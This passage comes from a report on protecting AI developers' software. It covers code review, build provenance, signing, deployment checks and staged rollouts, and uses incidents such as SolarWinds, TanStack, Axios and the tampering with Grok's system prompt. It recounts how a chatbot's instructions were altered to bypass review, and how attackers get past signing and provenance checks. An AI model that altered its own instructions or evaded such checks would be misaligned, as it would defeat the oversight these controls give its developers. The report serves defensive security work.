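A company cannot assume that its own reviewers would catch flaws at the rate found in either experiment. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment finished it. Reviewers who know the code might do better. But the experiments used common types of mistakes in a small amount of code, and the researchers had not tried to make them look harmless, whereas an insider who plants a flaw on purpose would.

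The 2021 results also show why two reviewers can miss the same flaw even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that half of all bad changes are as hard to spot as the SQL injection and half are as hard as the missing check. One reviewer would then miss about 57 percent on average. Two reviewers would both miss 12 percent of the easier flaws and 62 percent of the harder ones, or 37 percent overall. That is more than the 32 percent found by multiplying 57 percent by itself, because a flaw that is hard for one reviewer tends to be hard for the other. An attacker will also prefer flaws that are harder to spot.

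Some flaws are nearly invisible in a pull request. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that a reviewer with three minutes would never find a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of industry practitioners, describes commits that look harmless alone but become malicious in combination. A reviewer who approves such commits months apart may never compare them. The practitioners called human review error-prone but knew of no reliable automatic way to detect malicious commits that could replace it.

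Review also needs a second person whom the company has reason to trust. The practitioners pointed out that many open-source packages have only one or two active maintainers, so they can't meet this requirement. In the attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool, the attacker posed as a helpful volunteer and became a maintainer. AI developers depend on many packages with few maintainers, and strictly requiring a second approval in their own repositories doesn't change who reviewed the code they import.

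### The changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, bypassed the company's review process. A system prompt is text that a chatbot's developer places before each conversation to steer the model. It is configuration rather than program code, but changing a few sentences can alter every answer without a new build. Spradlin and colleagues observe that companies review configuration much less consistently than code, and that engineers who would never build production software from a private copy may change a setting without hesitation.

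At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on the social network X. The bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies. It added that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

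xAI had already given a similar explanation for a change in February 2025, which it blamed on a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder. After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It also promised more checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

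xAI did not explain how the person had got around the review, and the right repair depends on that. If the rule existed only as a policy, the company needed a protected branch. If an administrator used an override, it needed an alarm and a follow-up. And if the bot read its prompt from somewhere outside the repository, a stricter repository would have changed nothing until xAI also closed the other route.

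The company acted quickly on the first promise. Newsday reported instructions from the published prompts on the same Thursday xAI announced the change. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a bad instruction, but only after it has taken effect, and only if the published text matches what the bot uses.

Less than two months later, users complained about Grok's instructions again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July that xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. That day, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI apologized for them and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot.

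The July events may show that a change can go through the proper process and still do harm. They don't show that another employee evaded review. Two-person review can establish that a company approved a change, but it doesn't protect against a bad decision if the reviewer wants the same thing as the author. xAI has promised that no employee can alter the prompt alone, but its statements give outsiders no way to check this. An auditor would have to look at the settings and try to make an unreviewed change.

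### Delay and rubber-stamping

Many engineers object that requiring approval slows work down and becomes a formality once it is routine. Approval does cause delays. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) notes that developers often postpone reviews when they are busy, and cites a study in which Microsoft developers said getting timely feedback was their greatest difficulty with code review.

The length of the delay depends heavily on how a company organizes review. Sadowski and colleagues found that the whole review process took a median of less than four hours at Google, while earlier research found medians of about 15 to 20 hours on three Microsoft projects. They suggest that Google's reviews are faster because changes are small, one reviewer is enough and developers expect quick answers. Even four hours is too long for an urgent repair, which may need the emergency override. Reviewing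 also took Google's developers an average of 3.2 hours a week.

DORA, a research program on software delivery that now belongs to Google, surveys people who work in technology. Its 2019 report found that organizations delivered software less well when a change-approval board or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that this more formal approval made changes fail less often. The result is a correlation based on what respondents said about their own organizations, and the cause could run the other way, since a company whose changes keep failing may set up a board in response. It also concerns failed changes in general, not sabotage. Still, DORA recommends peer review, and its findings are a reason to have a colleague who understands the code approve changes instead of an outside board.

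The worry that approval becomes a formality is harder to answer. Most changes in the Google study drew no comment, and a log looks the same whether the reviewer read 24 good lines or read nothing. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, engineers' accounts gave 259 approvals, with a median of 6.5 per account on days when the account approved anything, and AI agents did at least part of the reviewing behind them. AI-written code adds to reviewers' workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the number of pull requests is growing faster than people can review them.

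Defenders of review reply that even a careless reviewer prevents anyone from acting alone. An insider has to show the malicious lines to a colleague and can't be sure the colleague won't read them. The process also leaves a record of the exact edits, who wrote them, who approved them and when, which helps engineers undo mistakes and investigators trace attacks.

The record is a stronger argument for review than deterrence is. A reviewer who approves everything lets the author, or a thief using the author's account, effectively act alone. Review deters insiders only while they believe that someone might read the change. The record remains useful even when review has failed, provided that the people whose changes it covers cannot edit it. But it can mislead. In the LiteLLM attack, the hackers supplied the approvals themselves, so an approval in the log did not prove that an independent person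 had looked at the change.

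## Building, signing and checking software before it runs

Reviewers approve source code, but production machines run a program that a build system makes from that code and outside packages. An attacker who alters the program during the build, or replaces it afterwards, doesn't have to get anything past a reviewer. A company therefore needs evidence that links the program to the approved code, and a system that checks this evidence before the program starts.

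SolarWinds had no such link. Many companies and US government agencies used its Orion software to monitor their networks, and attackers planted a program on the platform that built it. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate the attack, found that the program waited for an Orion build to begin, replaced one source file with a malicious version, and restored the original when the build was over. SolarWinds signed the altered software with its own key, so any customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The company sent the software out as an ordinary update in the spring of 2020. The attack did not come to light until December, and SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the update.

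### Isolated builds and provenance

In an isolated build, the build system starts a clean environment, copies in the approved source code and the packages on a fixed list, runs the build instructions, and then discards the environment. Nothing left over from an earlier build or stored on an engineer's laptop should be able to affect the result.

Build systems are hard to secure because build instructions are themselves programs. Anyone who can edit them, or add an installation script to a package, can run commands on the build system. Google says it has hardened its system for this reason, so that one build can't influence another or corrupt the provenance.

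The build system writes the provenance when the build finishes. In the format that SLSA recommends, the record identifies the finished program by its hash, a kind of fingerprint. It also lists the type of build, the parameters, the dependencies, and the platform that ran the build. For the engineer's rewritten token picker, the record might show that the company's official build system made the program with this hash from a particular revision of the inference repository, using these options and these 212 packages.

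The list of packages may have gaps. According to *package v1*, the documentation of a programming library for this format, the list's completeness is "best effort", even at the highest build level that SLSA now defines. If a package turns out to be malicious, a company can search its provenance records for programs that contain it. Finding none is reassuring, but a program could still contain the package if its list is incomplete.

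### Hashes and signatures

A computer calculates a hash from the contents of a file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash is always 256 bits long, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. The chance that two given different files have the same hash by accident is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two files that do.

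To sign a program, the build system applies a private key to the program's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature was made with that private key and for that exact file.

A valid signature proves that someone with use of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the code is safe, that anyone reviewed it, or that the key's owner meant to sign it, because someone who stole the key could produce an equally valid signature. An old version also keeps its valid signature after engineers find a serious flaw in it, so a machine that checks only the signature would accept the flawed version again.

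Signed provenance lets the machine check how a program was built, as well as who signed it. The machine can require that a particular build system made the program from a particular branch, and reject a program that an engineer built and signed at home. But this check can be no more reliable than the build system that filled in the record.

### The SLSA levels

SLSA grades how much a buyer, an auditor or a deployment check can rely on these records. Its specification once covered source code and builds on a single scale, then dropped source code in version 1.0. SLSA (2025) brought it back as a separate scale in version 1.2. The table summarizes both scales, based on SLSA's *Build* and *Source*.

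| Level | Main requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | None | Nothing |
| Build 1 | Provenance exists | Helps catch mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Reveals tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Makes tampering during the build much harder |
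| Source 1 | The company uses version control | Identifies each revision |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the history and records how each revision came about | Shows who changed what, and when |
| Source 3 | The system enforces the company's own rules on chosen branches | Gives evidence that the rules were in force |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch | Prevents one person from changing the code alone |

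Source Level 4 is the two-person rule. Either the author and one reviewer or two reviewers must approve the final version of a change, and approval for one branch does not carry over to another. SLSA also calls for evidence that a control has worked continuously. If an administrator briefly switches review off to merge a change, the record of continuous enforcement must restart, so an auditor could discover the gap long after review is switched back on.

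Level 4 has an exception for "trusted robots", programs that a company may allow to merge changes without two people agreeing to them. SLSA's example is Dependabot, a tool that updates a project's dependencies. The exception saves reviewers a lot of dull work, but it could also let a malicious package into the main branch soon after the package is released. A company that grants the exception should make the robot wait a few days before accepting a new version of a package.

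The build and source scales are independent. A company can reach Build Level 3 with its source at Level 1, so it may have strong evidence of how its software was built even though nobody reviewed the code. SLSA also rates a program separately from its dependencies, so a program at Build Level 3 may contain packages at Level 0.

A claim that a company "uses SLSA" is therefore hard to interpret without the scale and the level. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had a secure build pipeline with signature verification "using the SLSA framework", along with dependency scanning and package verification, but it did not name a level. The statement would be true of a pipeline that isolates every build, but it might also be true of one with much weaker guarantees. It also doesn't specify whether Anthropic checks signatures when a program starts in production or only earlier in the pipeline.

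### Genuine provenance on malicious packages

The TanStack attack of May 2026 shows how much the level matters. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) traces the attack to explain what provenance can and cannot do. TanStack built its packages on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for projects on GitHub. One job tested code proposed by outsiders, and a faulty setting let that code run with the project's own permissions. An attacker submitted code that put poisoned files in a cache, a store of downloads that later jobs reuse.

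When TanStack's genuine release job next ran, it loaded the poisoned files, which ran the attacker's code inside the job. That code copied a temporary login token from memory, obtained valid signatures and published the packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that all 84 malicious versions were published within six minutes.

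The provenance on those versions correctly listed the repository, release job and builder, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. But it couldn't show that someone else's code had been running inside the job.

Several reports described the packages as having Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disputes this and says that the provenance built into npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, reaches only Level 2. Level 3 requires that builds cannot poison each other's caches and that build steps cannot reach the platform's signing secrets, so a platform that met it would have blocked this route. SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification, but the requirements it cites are public and match what went wrong.

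At Level 3, a customer trusts the platform instead of having to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, as at Level 2. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared release procedure that its developers don't write, so whoever controls that procedure becomes a very attractive target. If attackers take over the platform, as they did at SolarWinds, keeping its builds separate from each other won't stop them.

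Two further measures would have helped at TanStack. The first is an alert for any job that publishes a package but ends in failure. Both release jobs that published malicious packages failed because a test step detected a problem, so such an alert could have revealed the attack within minutes. The second is to build important software again on a separate system and compare the hashes. A poisoned cache or an implant like the one at SolarWinds would make the two results differ, unless the attackers had reached both systems. The comparison works only if the same source always produces the same bytes, which takes some engineering because build tools often insert details such as the time in their output.

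A simpler provenance check might have worked further down the chain. The attack, named after the Shai-Hulud worm that spread through hundreds of npm packages in September 2025, also spread and reached Mistral's software development kits. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says that the malicious JavaScript versions did nothing because they called a file that didn't exist. But when a program on a Linux machine loaded the Python version, it fetched a second program that searched for passwords and keys. Mistral found no effect on its infrastructure.

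GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that Mistral's repository contained no tag, commit or release job for that version of the Python package. If Mistral's genuine releases carried provenance, a customer's system that required provenance would have rejected the package. The TanStack packages, however, would have passed the same rule.

### Keeping the signing keys

An attacker who copies a signing key can sign any software without going through the pipeline. OpenAI faced this possibility twice in the spring of 2026, and both incidents began with a third-party package.

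The first involved Axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek. In late March, attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, which were available for only a few hours. *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group and that the malware could open a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux.

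OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that an automated job in the company's process for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran one of those versions. The job had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps, and to the material for notarization, Apple's separate approval of Mac software. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran its steps, but treated the certificate as stolen and replaced it.

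OpenAI could not revoke the old certificate immediately without blocking some new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. It gave users until 8 May to update and prevented new notarizations in the meantime, so macOS would by default have refused a fake app signed with the old certificate. Apple's notarization check therefore gave OpenAI a month before it had to revoke the certificate. A company that relies on a signature alone would have to either break its own software immediately or let the thief's software keep passing the check until users had updated.

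OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration. The job selected one of its tools by a floating tag, a label that can move to a newer version, instead of naming an exact version by its hash. It also had no minimum age for new packages. Since the malicious versions disappeared within hours, waiting even one day would have kept them out. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so engineers need a way to let a particular version through early.

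OpenAI then began introducing such waiting periods, along with software that checks the provenance of new packages. It had not finished when the TanStack attack happened, six weeks after the Axios one. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the two affected devices didn't yet have the settings that would have prevented the download. The malware took a limited amount of credential material from the repositories that held the signing certificates, and OpenAI had to replace its Mac certificate again.

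OpenAI found no sign in either case that anyone had signed malware in its name. It hired an outside forensics firm each time, but the notices contain only OpenAI's own conclusions. The certificates protected apps on customers' devices, and nothing in either notice suggests that the keys for OpenAI's data centers were exposed. The same mistakes would be more serious in production, because a thief with the build system's key could forge provenance that a deployment check would accept.

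Developers should keep the signing key away from places where outside code runs, such as a job that installs packages from the internet. They should also keep it out of source repositories, which many engineers can copy. A separate signing service can hold the key in a hardware security module and accept requests only from the build system. The module prevents theft of the key, but it will sign anything an authorized requester sends, so the service should check provenance before signing and log every signature. For the most sensitive programs, the service can also ask for a second person's approval.

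Temporary keys reduce the harm from theft, though perhaps less than one would hope. The TanStack attackers had a short-lived token and needed only six minutes.

### Google's check before a program starts

Evidence about a build is useful only if a check blocks programs that lack it. Google's check is called Binary Authorization for Borg, after the system that starts and supervises programs across Google's data centers, much as Kubernetes does elsewhere. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) says that Google launches more than four billion containers (packages that hold a program and the files it needs) a week, too many for people to inspect one by one. Google's detailed description of this internal check dates from May 2024, and the system may have changed since.

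Each service on Borg must have its own policy that specifies which code and configuration may run under the service's identity. The service's owners write the policy. Because the policy is tied to the identity, the same program can be subject to strict rules where it handles customers' data and loose ones on a test system.

A policy has three requirements by default:

- The code must be auditable. Google must be able to trace the container back, through its provenance, to source code that people can read.
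- The code must be submitted. The build has to start from a specified place in Google's repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed the code.
- The configuration must be submitted. The options and parameters with which the program starts must have gone through the same process as the code.

Before Borg starts a program, its central controller checks with the authorization system whether the program meets the policy. The controller also issues the certificates that programs use to prove their identity to each other. If the program doesn't meet the policy, Borg doesn't start it and the controller issues no certificate, even if the person or automated system making the request has permission to deploy.

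Tying the check to the certificate makes it harder to evade. If an engineer managed to start the program by hand, it would have no certificate to prove its identity, and a data store that requires one should refuse it. An AI developer that uses this approach should make sure that the storage for its model weights requires a certificate. If the storage accepts any request from the right network, an unapproved program can read the weights as easily as an approved one.

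Google also checks running programs at least once a day, because a policy may have become stricter since they started or someone may have used the emergency flag that skips the first check. If this daily check finds a violation, it notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with it. A thief could do a lot in the hours before they act, so the check is better suited to finding forgotten programs than to stopping an attack.

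Some services face weaker rules. Those without access to sensitive data may have no policy, or one that requires only auditable code. Google allows exceptions for other services in rare circumstances, but doesn't publish how many there are. Google is also a frontier AI developer, but its document doesn't cover how the rules apply to the services that run its models.

### Two requests to deploy the same program

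Suppose an AI developer has built a similar check, and the engineer's new inference engine is ready. Only programs with the service identity "model-serving" can read the weights. That identity's policy uses Google's three default requirements. These details are invented, since Google doesn't publish its checks in this form.

An on-call engineer asks to start the new version with the options in the reviewed configuration file. The controller calculates the hash of the container and finds the same hash in a provenance record with a valid signature from the build system. The record shows that the code came from the main branch. The controller then compares the requested options with the submitted file and finds no difference. It issues the certificate, the program starts, and the storage system lets it load the weights.

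An hour later, customers complain of strange answers. To see what they typed, the engineer asks to restart the same program with one extra option, which writes every customer's full prompt to a log.

| Check | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| May this person deploy under the "model-serving" identity? | Yes | Yes |
| Does genuine provenance match this exact container? | Yes | Yes |
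| Did the code come from the approved branch? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the options match the submitted configuration? | Yes | No |
| Result | Program starts and receives a certificate | Program doesn't start |

A check of signatures alone would have allowed the second request, because the program hadn't changed and its signature doesn't cover the command that starts it. The engineer probably meant no harm, but the option would have copied private conversations to a place with weaker protection, and someone who had stolen the engineer's account could have made the same request. The engineer can now propose the option as a change to the configuration file, and a reviewer might suggest logging only the failed requests.

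The check would miss any package or new set of instructions that the engine downloads while running, because the download never passes through the controller. Much AI software is written in Python, where programs commonly install packages as they start up. The company has to put everything the program needs into the container and block the program from fetching more. It should also treat any file that the program rereads later, such as a system prompt, as configuration that needs its own check.

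Lees and Chuvakin recommend that a company starting from nothing begin with a trial period in which the system only reports what it would have blocked. The company would then enforce a first rule, that production accepts only software signed by the official build system, and could add others later. Google began with reporting alone but found that its staff spent their time repairing violations instead of preventing them. It now usually enforces the rules on new projects from the start. Lees and Chuvakin's article also promotes a product Google sells to cloud customers and doesn't always distinguish that product from Google's internal system, so the article is more useful as practical advice than as evidence of what Google does.

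Anthropic applies a related idea to employees' laptops, which run only programs on an approved list. The company says this blocks less sophisticated malware. The list may not stop a malicious package, because engineers need the program that loads the package, so the list will normally include that program.

### Firmware and the host system

A deployment check can't protect the weights if someone has tampered with the host system or firmware beneath it. Secure boot extends signature checks to these lower layers. When a server powers up, a small program that the manufacturer permanently built into a chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware checks the next piece before running it, and so on up to the operating system. Every later check depends on this chip, called the hardware root of trust, and no software can rewrite its built-in program.

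The server can also prove to other machines what it has loaded. A security chip records the hash of each piece of software during startup and signs the list on request, a process called remote attestation. The request contains a fresh random number, so a compromised server can't replay an answer from before it was compromised. An AI developer could keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to servers whose list matches the approved one. Secure boot alone would accept outdated firmware with a valid signature, unless the manufacturer has blocked older versions. With attestation, the developer can decide for itself which versions to accept.

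Many components of an AI server besides its main processor run their own firmware, including the graphics chips, the network cards and the controller for remote administration. An attacker needs only one component whose firmware nobody checks. Google designed a security chip called Titan for its servers. In Amazon's Nitro system, a security chip on the main board controls access to the stored firmware. In May 2024, OpenAI called for AI chips whose identity and integrity can be verified, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reach the chip. It presented this as something the industry still had to develop, so the statement isn't evidence that OpenAI's own machines worked this way.

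Secure boot has also failed because of careless key handling. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models, including some servers, relied on a master key that a supplier had intended only for testing. The key's name included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and its private half had leaked onto a public website. An attacker with administrator access to one of those machines could have made malicious startup software pass the check, and a buyer would have seen only that secure boot was switched on.

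The machines that build software need the same protection, since a build can't be trustworthy if the operating system beneath it isn't. SLSA is drafting a scale for build environments that should help detect tampering with their core components, but it isn't part of version 1.2. A developer that rents its machines has to ask the cloud company for attestation results and for the list of approved hashes to compare them with. If the company supplies both and nobody else can examine the firmware, a match shows that the machine runs what the company intended, but not that the company's release process was sound.

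### Signed model files

Production systems load model weights as well as programs. Google's three requirements don't cover weights, because they come out of a training run and no reviewer can read them. In some file formats, such as Python's "pickle", a saved model can also contain commands that run as soon as a program opens the file, so someone who can replace the model may be able to run their own code.

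To sign a model, a company calculates a hash for each of its files, lists the hashes and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. Hashing takes little time. If a processor core can hash one gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes on one core, or about a minute on 16 cores sharing the files.

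A model's signature shows that the server has loaded the files the training team signed. Checking it would reveal a copy that was corrupted, or that somebody altered on the way to a cloud provider. But a model that learned a backdoor during training still gets a valid signature. Training the model again and comparing hashes is seldom an option either, because training costs too much and rarely produces exactly the same numbers twice.

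The deployment policy should also name the exact model that is allowed to run. A company may have dozens of validly signed models, including experimental ones without safety training and outdated classifiers. If an attacker swapped in one of these, or an engineer did so by mistake, the signature check would still pass. This matters most for safety classifiers, because an outdated one would keep running but block less.

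### Public logs of released software

A company can sign two versions of a program, publish one and quietly give the other to a single target. Both signatures are valid, so the target can't tell that everyone else received something different. A transparency log is meant to prevent this. It is a public list that anyone can check their own copy against. Its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. The log combines the hashes of its entries in a tree, so a computer can confirm an entry without downloading the whole list. The number of hashes it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so 20 are enough for a log of about a million entries (2²⁰ ≈ 1 million).

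Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a user's own device. When it announced the system in June 2024, Apple said it would list every production software release in a public log. A user's device sends requests only to servers that prove, through remote attestation, that they are running software in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software for outside researchers to inspect. If an insider ran an altered version on a server without first adding it to the public log, users' devices would refuse to send that server any data.

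This gives outsiders more to check than any of the company statements about access or review. It still depends on Apple's chips and on someone studying what Apple publishes. A malicious release that came through the official pipeline would appear in the log like any other release.

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI would find it harder to copy Apple's approach in full, because they change their serving software often, run it on several companies' machines and have commercial reasons to keep the code private. They could, however, publish only the hashes and show the software behind them to an auditor. Customers could then confirm that they were all getting a listed version, and the developer could not later deny having run it.

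## Releasing a change in stages

A program can pass review, be built in isolation, pass every signature check and still fail as soon as customers use it. Test machines never quite match production, which has far more hardware, of more kinds, and receives far more requests, including stranger ones. An operator who releases changes in stages accepts that some bad ones will reach production and tries to limit the harm to a few machines.

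Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published an unusually exact timetable for its rollouts. The timetable describes the company's practice as of June 2020, when AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) announced the article containing it.

### From the test environment to the first machine

A change at AWS first goes through test environments that the company calls alpha, beta and gamma. In alpha and beta, automated tests send the service requests like those a customer would make, as well as invalid requests that it should refuse. Gamma has the same settings, alarms and monitoring as production. It runs in several regions, because a change can work in one region and fail in another.

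Gamma also has a one-machine stage. AWS describes putting the new version on a single machine, leaving the old version on the others, and watching how they run together for perhaps 30 minutes or an hour. The two versions have to work side by side because a rollout keeps both in production for days. If the new version saves data in a format the old one can't read, customers will get errors from machines still running the old version.

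In production, the pipeline releases the change in waves, which are groups of regions that receive it together. Each wave starts with one machine in each region or part of a region. The pipeline then replaces the old version on at most a third of a region's machines at a time, so the rest can carry the load. Some teams replace only five percent at a time but roll back a third at a time, which makes sense because a rollback is usually more urgent than a release.

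A region contains several availability zones, each with its own data centers, and customers often keep a backup in a second zone. The pipeline therefore changes only one zone of a region at a time. In its guidance, AWS still lists this among the most important rules for its own deployments.

An AI developer may have a handful of very large clusters instead of dozens of regions. It can still release a change in waves, for example by updating one cluster, one type of chip or a less popular model before the others.

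### How long the waits add up to

The first two waves at AWS each cover one region, first a quiet one and then a busy one where customers will probably use every part of the new code. In the company's example, the third wave covers three regions, the fourth up to 12 and the fifth the rest. The typical pipeline pauses for at least an hour after every one-machine stage. It waits at least 12 hours after the first wave, when engineers know least about the change, and at least two to four hours after each later wave.

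Suppose a service has six waves. The six one-machine stages take 6 hours of waiting, the first wave adds 12, and the other five add 2 to 4 hours each:

- Shortest: 6 × 1 + 12 + 5 × 2 = 28 hours
- Longest: 6 × 1 + 12 + 5 × 4 = 38 hours

These are minimum waits. A typical rollout takes four or five business days, because installing the software takes time and individual zones have further waits. The pipeline also starts deployments only when engineers can respond quickly, which excludes nights, weekends and holidays, and many teams exclude Fridays and late afternoons too. If a team makes the permitted hours too short, changes pile up and go out together, so engineers have more of them to check when something breaks.

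Waiting an hour reveals little about a change if nobody uses the changed part of the program during that time. The pipelines at AWS can therefore also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function. An AI developer that changes how its servers handle very long prompts should count only very long prompts toward that minimum, since short ones would not test the change.

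### When the pipeline rolls back

During the rollout and the waits, the pipeline monitors an alarm that combines many measurements, including error rates, delays, processor use and errors in the logs. If the alarm goes off, the pipeline reinstalls the previous version, often before the engineer on call has started investigating.

An alarm on a region's overall error rate can miss a fault in the first stage of a release. Suppose one machine in ten runs the new version and fails a fifth of its requests. The region's error rate rises by only two percentage points, which may not trigger the alarm. The one-machine stage therefore needs its own alarm that measures only the requests this machine handled. A fault in one service can also show up first in another, so the pipelines at AWS roll back all of a team's ongoing deployments in a region if any of the team's services there raises a serious alarm.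 This sometimes reverses a change that didn't cause the fault, but releasing it again later takes little effort.

A rollback works only if the old version can still run, and it may not if the new version has converted a database into a form the old one can't read. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers avoid this when they move a service to a new database. The service writes new data to both databases but reads only from the old one, while a background program copies the older data across. If something goes wrong, engineers delete the new database and redeploy the old code. On some teams at AWS, reviewers also use a checklist to check whether engineers can roll the change back without problems.

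Rollback also requires the deployment check to accept the previous version. But if the new version fixed a security flaw, an attacker could bring the flaw back by deploying the old one. A reasonable compromise is to approve the previous version for a limited time, and to repair a faulty security fix with a newer version instead of rolling back.

### How Microsoft and Meta do it

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, uses much the same order. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) lists test environments called stage, canary and pilot, then a region with light traffic, a region with heavier traffic, one region from each pair of regions, and finally the other region in each pair. A customer with a backup in the paired region therefore still has one copy on the old version until the last step.

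Azure's main difficulty was finding out which change had caused a fault. Engineers started more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45 percent of the clusters had more than one rollout on the same day. Machines also fail for reasons unrelated to software updates. Microsoft already had tests, a rollout policy and a local monitor for each component. It added Gandalf, a system that monitors all rollouts at once.

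Gandalf looks for unusual increases in faults and compares them with the rollouts in progress. It treats an update as a more likely cause if the fault starts soon after the update or occurs mainly on the updated machines. If the same fault was already appearing before the update, the update probably didn't cause it. Gandalf then estimates whether the damage is serious enough to stop the rollout. A quick analysis covers the hour before and after each deployment and takes about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

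In one case, Gandalf stopped an update to the service that creates virtual machines. The team behind it insisted that the errors were unrelated, and the release manager let the rollout continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage for the same reason. The team then investigated more thoroughly and found that its update was at fault. A rollout system should record these overrides, because the people most eager to release a change often decide whether an alarm is irrelevant.

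Meta releases some software much faster. Its largest service, which runs the code behind its web pages on more than half a million machines, gets a new version every three hours. Servers that handle Meta employees' traffic receive it first, then servers with two percent of production traffic, then the rest. Meta may tolerate this pace because a fault in its web code mainly affects its own products, whereas business customers may build their own systems on AWS. Meta is far slower to update background programs that run on every machine. The release process for one of these has 43 stages and can take more than a week.

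Conveyor, Meta's deployment tool, can check updated machines against a fixed limit (such as 90 percent processor use), against machines still on the old version, or against their own measurements from before the update. Comparing old and new versions running at the same time is usually fairest, because traffic rises and falls during the day.

Many companies make rollback easier by running the new version on a complete second set of machines and gradually moving traffic to it. If the version is bad, they send the traffic back. Meta would need another half a million machines to do this for its largest service, so it updates the existing machines in place. AI developers that are short of graphics chips will often have to update in place too. They can still keep a few spare machines on the old version, which is enough to compare the two versions but not to move all traffic back instantly.

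Conveyor also cancels releases that contain a known bug from a shared library, because the service's owners may not know that their program uses the library. Grubic and colleagues report that about 14 percent of programs awaiting deployment contained such a bug. Conveyor can find these programs only if it has a record of what each one contains, so accurate provenance helps with ordinary bugs as well as attacks.

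About 44 percent of Meta's pipelines deploy machine-learning models. Meta serves tens of thousands of models with about ten inference programs, so one faulty program could affect thousands of models. When an inference program changes, the pipeline can release the new version for less important models first. Meta releases new model files separately from new programs, because restarting a server and loading gigabytes of data for every model update would take expensive chips out of use. Instead, each server replaces the old model piece by piece while still answering requests.

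### How large the early stages should be

A first stage may show no failures only because it included too few machines. If a change breaks 0.5 percent of machines at random, the chance that a stage of *n* machines includes at least one broken machine is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Machines in the stage | Chance that at least one is faulty |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 400 | about 87% |
| 598 | 95% |

A stage of ten machines would therefore miss this fault about 19 times out of 20. However, if one of the ten breaks, ten percent of the stage is failing, which will trigger almost any alarm. A stage of 400 will have two broken machines on average, or 0.5 percent of the stage, which can be hard to distinguish from the normal error rate. An operator needs both small and large stages, and in the larger ones it should check the average and also look for individual machines that behave differently from the rest.

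The calculation also assumes that the faulty machines are scattered at random, which is often untrue. In one Azure rollout, an update script for network cards missed one hardware version, and operating systems began to crash. In another, an update failed only in one French region, because another component there had a compatibility bug. If a company knows which types of hardware it has, a first stage with one machine of each type is much better than one with ten machines picked at random. A developer that runs its model on three kinds of chip would need at least three machines, and more if the servers differ in other ways.

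Some faults also take time to appear. Li and colleagues write that most catastrophic problems at Azure appeared within an hour of a rollout, but the crashes from the network-card update took 24 to 72 hours to appear. At AWS, a change released in six waves with the minimum waits could be close to the last wave before the first such crash. A typical rollout takes four or five days, which offers more protection, but only if the alarm still monitors the early regions after the change has moved on.

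### What the measurements show

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) is an early Google study of how changes and failures go together. It analyzed 103 reports, from a two-year period, that engineers wrote after serious failures in Google's data-center and long-distance networks. In nearly 70 of these failures, a planned operation such as an upgrade or repair was under way on the equipment that failed. Google has rebuilt much of its network since then, so the findings are historical.

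Some of the failures may have coincided with an operation by chance, since Google scheduled 58 such operations in a typical week. The reports also leave out repeats of earlier failures. The study is good evidence that networks are at risk during planned work, but it can't show how risky a single operation is.

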